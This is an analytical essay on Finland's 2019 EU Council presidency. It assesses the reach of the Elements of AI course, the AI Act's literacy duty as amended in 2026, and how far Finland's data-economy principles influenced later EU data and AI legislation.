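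The Finnish government did not claim to have met the target. Its closing statement, the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*, noted that the pandemic had delayed many launches, and Ville Valtonen of Reaktor called the launch "only the first step towards the one per cent target". The pandemic is a fair excuse for the late launches but probably does not explain most of the shortfall, and Finland's own quick success seems to have been unusual. Sweden had offered the course since May 2019, but only about 41,000 people had registered there by May 2021, against a goal of 150,000, according to *Elements of AI*, a page from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that helped to pay for the course.

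By July 2026 more than two million people from over 170 countries had registered for the course. One per cent of the EU is about 4.5 million people, so the course would have missed its target even if all of these registrations had come from EU residents. There is no comparable recent figure for EU residents or for completions, so nobody outside the project can say how many Europeans have taken the course. It is also unclear how many would have found the English version without Finland's gift.

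The project has lasted better in some places than in others. Luxembourg has made it part of its national AI strategy, and about 250 people came to the closing conference of its 2026 edition, according to Chronicle.lu (2026). But the Austrian version no longer has a national partner to maintain it, and the Elements of AI page for Ireland refers people to the global site for the most up-to-date course. Having an up-to-date course matters because AI has changed so much since 2018. FCAI's *Many paths to learning about AI* mentions that Roos wrote a new section on generative AI, but this helps only people whose version includes it.

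### Who takes the course and what they learn

Most of the evidence is about who the learners are. In a 2019 survey of about 2,400 learners, half of them Finns, 62% had permanent jobs, 14% were students and 4% were retired. About 40% had a university degree. Women make up around 40% of participants worldwide, which is high for a computing course, and a quarter of learners are over 45. The Finnish government's closing statement said that men and women had been equally interested across Europe, but its own figures from that spring show that about 55% of EU participants were men.

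Heintz and Roos looked more closely at people who took the course for university credit in Sweden, which required passing a short test after finishing the online material. Between autumn 2019 and autumn 2020, 5,420 people registered and 2,606 of them (48%) passed. Their average age was 33, and the oldest was 83. Students rated the university course 4.4 out of 5 in 2020.

People who want university credit are likely to be more motivated than most. Of everyone who registered for the Swedish version, 19.4% finished, against 11.9% worldwide. Heintz and Roos compare this with an average of 3.1% on edX, a large American online course platform, so Elements of AI seems unusually good at keeping learners.

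None of this shows how much people learned, because the study did not test what they knew before they started. It also does not show whether they later used AI more carefully or took more part in public debate. In 2021 the universities of Helsinki and Jyväskylä were running a survey with Reaktor on how the course had affected people. That could be useful, but people's own accounts are weaker evidence than tests before and after the course.

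### Is basic education the right tool?

Roos's case for teaching everyone is mainly political. In Fanni (2019), *#Tekoälyaika*, an article published just before Finland's presidency, Roos says that the most important questions about AI are not technological, and that a society cannot settle them democratically if some groups are missing from the discussion. People can judge whether a recommendation system should choose their news without being able to build one, but it helps to know that the system learns from their past behaviour and that somebody chose its goal.

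In the same article Holger Hoos, a co-founder of the European AI research network CLAIRE, agrees that citizens and politicians know too little about AI. But he adds that political decisions depend on experts, and that it would be very problematic if people who know less about AI were to develop, run or monitor these systems. An introductory course does little to produce such experts. Heintz has acknowledged this limit, telling AI Sweden, a national AI centre, that the course offers general basic knowledge and does not teach people to build their own AI platform.

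This objection is serious only if Finland meant the course to replace specialist training, and there is no sign that it did. The promise to boost Europe's digital leadership is harder to defend, because teaching more people the basics of AI does not make Europe a leader in the field.

Accountability is a bigger problem. If a bank uses software to reject a loan application, an applicant who has taken the course may suspect that the training data were biased and know what to ask. But the course cannot give them access to the data or make the bank answer. For that they need legal rights and a regulator with enough expertise to check the bank's reply. Public understanding can create pressure for such rules and help people use them, though probably not much when so few people have taken the course.

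### The AI literacy duty in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a duty on education, but it is aimed at organisations. From February 2025, the original Article 4 required companies and public bodies that supply AI systems or use them in their work to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough AI literacy. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly and understand its risks.

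In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment that would have replaced the requirement with much softer measures to encourage AI literacy, in order to reduce paperwork (Digital Watch, *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*). *AI literacy is not a luxury* (2026), an opinion piece from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, criticised the change as part of a wider weakening of the EU's approach to AI, which it said was built on trust.

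Parliament and the Council agreed a compromise, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, as quoted by 9am (2026), a website for freelancers. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. KI-Campus, a German learning platform, welcomed the result in *EU AI Act* (2026) because the duty remains mandatory. In late 2026, Article 4 therefore still applies in a weaker form, covering people who work with AI on an organisation's behalf but not entitling the general public to training.

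There is no sign that Finland's gift led to Article 4. The clearest link between them is that the course's makers now use the law to sell training. The Elements of AI page for Ireland advertises training for companies with the claim that the Act makes AI training mandatory for all staff who use tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. This claim goes further than the amended text, which requires supportive measures but does not prescribe a course. An employer could presumably count the free version of the course as one of those measures.

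## Did Finland's work on data and algorithms shape later EU policy?

Some of Finland's most detailed ideas about controlling algorithms are in its papers on data. In February 2020, seven weeks after the presidency ended, the Commission published plans for data and AI that are similar to those ideas in several places. But the Commission did not credit the presidency, and most of the similarities have an earlier or more likely source.

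### Why Finland approached AI through data

Finland had argued since January 2019 that AI could not spread without a working data economy. Finland's discussion paper for telecommunications ministers, *European Union as a hub for ethical data use* (Council of the EU, 2019), set out three worries about that economy: the largest companies were accumulating data that others could not get, people would lose trust if privacy and security weakened, and Europe lacked proper structures for exchanging data fairly and legally.

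Finland thought that access and trust supported each other. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to copy, correct, delete and move their data. Finland argued that these rights achieve little unless organisations provide easy tools for using them. It had told education ministers that people would share more data if they had such tools.

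Others in Brussels were already calling for regulation of the datasets on which AI depends. Agence Europe's *Finnish Presidency of Council of the EU consults on data economy* reported that Commission officials had noted many such requests while preparing candidate commissioners for their hearings.

### The data principles

Finland put a draft of its principles online in September 2019 and asked people to rank them, comment on them and judge whether they were feasible. It released the final version at a data economy conference that three Finnish ministries organised in Helsinki on 25 and 26 November. Finland described the principles as "input for further work on data policy" in a note to ministers, the Council of the EU's *High-Level Conference on the Data Economy in Helsinki, 25-26 November 2019* (2019). Ministers did not adopt the principles, which remained a Finnish text.

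According to Agence Europe, Finland planned to use the comments in drafting conclusions on the data economy for the summit of EU leaders on 12 and 13 December. But the leaders' conclusions were mostly about climate, the EU budget and foreign affairs, and did not address the data economy.

The eight-page *Principles for a human-centric, thriving and balanced data economy* has six headings:

- Access. Companies should be able to get the business data they need on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and publicly funded data should be open.
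- Share. Data should come in standard formats, so that other people's systems can reuse it automatically.
- Act. People should be able to see their data, manage its reuse and move it to another service. They should also be able to understand how automated decisions use it.
- Trust. Businesses should respect human rights and build in privacy and security from the start.
- Innovate. Data markets should be open to everyone on equal terms.
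- Learn. People and organisations should keep updating their skills, and laws, taxes and social security may have to change too.

"Access" was the boldest of these. Finland wanted to replace exclusive ownership of data with explicit rights to use it. If a tractor collects data about a farmer's soil, for example, the farmer, the manufacturer and an independent repair firm might each have a right to use some of it. A manufacturer could object that it has less reason to collect data if its rivals can ask for it. Finland allowed restrictions if they were well defined and justified, and said access must not compromise privacy, property or secrecy. This leaves companies a lot of room to refuse access, because they can call almost any dataset a trade secret and Finland did not say who would settle disputes.

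Under "trust", Finland called for algorithms to be traceable and explainable, for logs of how systems process data, and for accountability for both intended and unintended consequences. If an insurer uses software to set its prices, traceability lets an inspector find out which data and which version of the program produced a particular price. Explainability means the customer can get reasons they can understand. Accountability means somebody must answer for the result, even if nobody meant to overcharge a particular group. Finland also wanted enough transparency for people to check whether the data behind a decision were representative.

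None of this was new, since the Ethics Guidelines had covered traceability, explanation and accountability in April. But Finland did add that the EU needed to discuss how machines' decisions affect people's lives "and, thereafter, what types of binding rules are in order". It seems to have expected some binding rules, though it did not propose any.

### The debate on 3 December

Sanna Marin, the minister for transport and communications, chaired the telecommunications ministers' debate in Brussels a week before she became prime minister. Finland asked three questions:

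1. What does the EU urgently need to do to boost its data economy and become a "hub for ethical data use"?
2. How can it encourage companies to share data with each other over the next five years?
3. What can it do to make algorithms and autonomous systems human-centric, private and secure, so that people trust the data economy?

The third question came closer to AI regulation than anything Finland had asked education ministers, but Finland was cautious in the paper behind it. Finland wrote that it remained to be seen whether algorithms would need "mandatory or voluntary control mechanisms", at least in sectors with a greater risk of harm, such as self-driving cars. It also thought new technology did not necessarily require new legislation and that regulation should generally become less technical and more focused on goals.

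All the ministers welcomed the focus on data, according to the Council of the EU's summary of the meeting. Most thought the GDPR had put the EU in a good position to lead on human-centric data use, though some wanted clearer guidance on the law. The ministers disagreed about data sharing between companies. Several wanted to encourage it strongly but keep it voluntary, while others thought legal obligations might be necessary if encouragement failed.

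By December, several delegations were suggesting that it should be possible to audit both algorithms and the organisations that use AI. Finland had floated a similar idea in July, an "ethical audit" for the digital assistants that police might use, but the December suggestion applied across the economy. It is probably the most specific request for control of AI in the public records of the presidency's ministerial debates. The summary does not name the countries or specify who would carry out the audits and whether they would be compulsory. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2019) do not mention audits and conclude that the exchange provided "valuable guidance".

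Ministers were also due to discuss AI and automation over an informal lunch, according to a briefing the Council of the EU published before the meeting, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2019). Neither the minutes nor the summary of the telecommunications items covers the lunch, so it is unclear whether ministers went any further there.

### The failure on ePrivacy

At the same meeting, Finland had hoped to make progress on a bill, the ePrivacy regulation. It would have protected the confidentiality of electronic communications, including metadata such as whom a person called, when and from where. It would also have extended the rules for traditional telecoms companies to messaging apps and web-based email, and changed the rules on cookies. The Commission had proposed it in January 2017, and Parliament had been ready to negotiate since that October, but the governments still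 had no common position.

Finland proposed solutions to all the main disputes, including how to prevent the spread of child abuse images, how long companies should retain data, and how the rules would apply to machines that communicate with each other. But Agence Europe's *Discussion on ethical data use on agenda of EU ministers* reported that member states' ambassadors did not support Finland's text. Ministers therefore only took note of a progress report.

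It is hard to blame Finland much for failing to get an agreement, since the five presidencies before it had also failed, as did the next two before Portugal succeeded in February 2021. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the bill. Still, a presidency usually has most influence in this kind of negotiation, and the bill concerned privacy, on which Finland's case for trust depended.

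### The White Paper on AI

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020, set out options for an AI law. Binding requirements would apply mainly to high-risk AI, which the Commission proposed to identify by both the sector and the particular use. Hospitals are a high-risk sector, for example, but a fault in a hospital's appointment system would not normally be serious enough to justify new rules. High-risk systems would have to pass a check in advance, which could include testing the algorithms and the data. Developers of other systems could apply for a voluntary label.

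This is the strongest argument that Finland influenced AI law. Three months earlier, Finland had raised the possibility of mandatory or voluntary controls, at least in riskier sectors, citing self-driving cars as an example. The Commission also listed transport as a possible high-risk sector, and it wanted testing centres to enable independent audits, as several delegations had suggested in December.

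But Finland had only raised the possibility, and others had gone further. The Commission mentioned three countries in this part of the White Paper: Germany, Denmark and Malta. Malta had a voluntary certification system and Denmark a prototype data ethics seal. In its October 2019 report, Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation, from none for harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous. This proposal came first and was much closer to what the Commission later did than anything in Finland's papers.

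The decision to regulate has an even clearer source in a promise by Ursula von der Leyen. In July 2019, when she was about to become Commission president, she said she would put forward AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. She took office on 1 December, two days before the telecommunications ministers met. The White Paper came out within the 100 days and cited her promise on its first page, though it was a consultation and not a bill.

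In deciding what the law should require, the European Commission relied on the Ethics Guidelines and on feedback from more than 350 organisations that had tested the assessment list. The Commission learned from this trial that, in many sectors, existing law did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. Finland's principles included two of these three, but the Commission already had both from the Expert Group. A Finn chaired that group, but not on behalf of the presidency.

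The wording is also slightly similar. The Commission wanted the EU to become "a global hub for data", while Finland had wanted a hub for ethical data use. This probably means very little, because "hub" is a common word in EU documents.

### The data strategy

The European Commission's *A European strategy for data* (2020), published the same day, refers to Finland's national laws but mentions neither the presidency nor the data principles. It cites the Finnish Forest Act, which requires forest owners to share information with the authorities, and a law that lets researchers and others reuse health and social data. It also names Findata, the authority that grants permits under the second law, as one of the national initiatives on which the EU could build.

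Several of the Commission's arguments were similar to Finland's. Both thought that people lacked simple tools for using their GDPR rights, and both preferred flexible rules to very detailed ones. The Commission planned nine "data spaces", in which organisations in one field could pool and exchange data. Finland's paper had named mobility, health, energy and agriculture as sectors where companies might need a regulatory push to share data, and all four were among the nine. But these are fairly obvious choices, and the Commission had held its own workshops on data spaces.

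Finland wanted access to data by default, whereas the Commission's general principle was that sharing should be voluntary. The Commission would consider a compulsory right of access only within a particular sector and where competition law could not solve a market failure. Its position was closer to what many ministers had said on 3 December than to Finland's principles. If the presidency influenced the strategy at all, it may have been by showing the Commission how reluctant some governments were to go further.

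Finnish officials do not seem to have claimed the strategy as their own. Slides from Finland's transport ministry, dated the day after the strategy came out, present the principles and then the Commission's plans without suggesting that the principles led to the plans (Engdahl, 2020, *Data Economy towards human-centric, thriving and balanced data economy in EU*).

### Data intermediaries

Data intermediaries appear in Finland's principles and later became the subject of an EU law, so they make a good test case. An intermediary connects people or organisations that have data with those that want to use it. For example, a patient might let one manage the readings from a heart monitor, pass them to a research project, and stop doing so when asked. Finland wrote in November 2019 that "data intermediaries or operators" could build trust and make it easier to move data between services.

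Three months later, the Commission suggested that it might regulate "novel data intermediaries" to guarantee they were neutral. It proposed the Data Governance Act in November 2020, and the EU adopted it in 2022. Under the Act, intermediaries must notify the authorities and run the service through a separate legal entity, and they may not use the data for their own purposes.

The order of events is consistent with Finnish influence, but the European Commission's footnotes cite other sources. For neutral intermediaries, they cite Germany's Data Ethics Commission and a European Commission staff paper. For the broader idea that people should decide in detail what happens to their data, they name the MyData movement, among others. Finland's principles do not mention neutrality, which is central to the law.

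The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020) for the Act also omits the presidency from its political history. That history begins with a summit in March 2019, before Finland's presidency began, and continues with the data strategy and the conclusions that governments adopted in 2020.

However, the MyData movement, which campaigns for people to control their own data, developed largely in Finland, and the Finnish transport ministry published a white paper on the idea in 2015, four years before the presidency. "Operator" is MyData's own term for an intermediary. So Finland's presidency and the Commission probably both drew on this movement, which some Finnish officials had supported for years.

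The movement also lobbied on its own behalf. MyData's *The European data strategy is all about YOU* (2020) welcomed the strategy enthusiastically, counting 65 uses of words such as "individual", "human" and "person" in 34 pages. When a draft of the Data Governance Act leaked that autumn, MyData (2020) studied it for a few days and wrote twelve pages of comments, which covered the separation of intermediaries from a company's other business and their duty to act in the interests of the people they serve. MyData's lobbying was therefore a more direct route to influencing the law than the data principles were.

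In its February 2021 position paper, *Finnish views on the future Data Act*, the Finnish government pointed out that the Data Governance Act would not create any new rights of access to data. It considered this an important omission and wanted the next law, the Data Act, to create such rights. Two of the paper's headings, on a "thriving" and a "balanced" data economy, come from the 2019 principles, so Finland at least was still using them.

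The Finnish Government's *The Data Act* (October 2021) states that the human-centred approach had "especially gained a place in the policy discussions" during Finland's presidency. This modest claim is probably fair. By 2021, Finland saw access rights directly between companies as the main tool, with intermediaries in a supporting role.

### The revised Coordinated Plan and the AI Act

The European Commission presented its proposal for the AI Act and a revised Coordinated Plan together in April 2021. The Commission had promised in its White Paper to revise the plan by the end of 2020, so Finnish influence is not needed to explain the revision. The revised plan treats data and computing power as conditions for developing AI, much as Finland did, but data was already a main theme of the 2018 plan.

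In its explanatory memorandum for the AI Act, the Commission again started from von der Leyen's promise. It also listed earlier political support from the governments, including the Council conclusions of February 2019, adopted under Romania's presidency, and conclusions drawn up under Germany's presidency in October 2020. The list includes nothing from Finland's presidency, which fell between the two. One likely reason is that policy debates produce no adopted text, so Finland left the Commission very little to cite.

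The AI Act contains much of what Finland meant by "trust". Developers of high-risk systems must use sufficiently representative data, and the systems must keep logs and allow human oversight. But these requirements follow the Ethics Guidelines and the White Paper. The Act is also weaker on outside audits than some delegations may have wanted in 2019, because developers can do the required check themselves for most of the high-risk uses it lists.

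### Finland's later positions and the state of the rules

Finland did not push for strict AI law after its presidency. In October 2020, it was one of 14 countries that signed a Danish-led paper urging the Commission to rely on voluntary measures where possible and to make the high-risk category the exception. This was consistent with Finland's view in 2019 that new technology did not always need new legislation, but it fit less well with the data principles, which had seemed to imply that binding rules would follow.

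Finland continued to approach AI through data. In its February 2021 paper, it wanted algorithms to be able to learn from several data sources without anyone pooling or passing on the data. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a 2024 survey, describes a Finnish project for 2025–26 to coordinate AI policy and the data economy together. Finland's main digital strategy, from 2022, does not treat AI as a separate topic, but the government plans to add it in later updates.

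The Coordinated Plan formally runs until 2027, but newer programmes, such as the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, have largely replaced it. As of late 2026, the AI Act is only partly in operation. Its bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. The amendments of July 2026 softened the duty on AI literacy and postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements for logs and representative data, which Finland asked for in 2019, do not yet apply.
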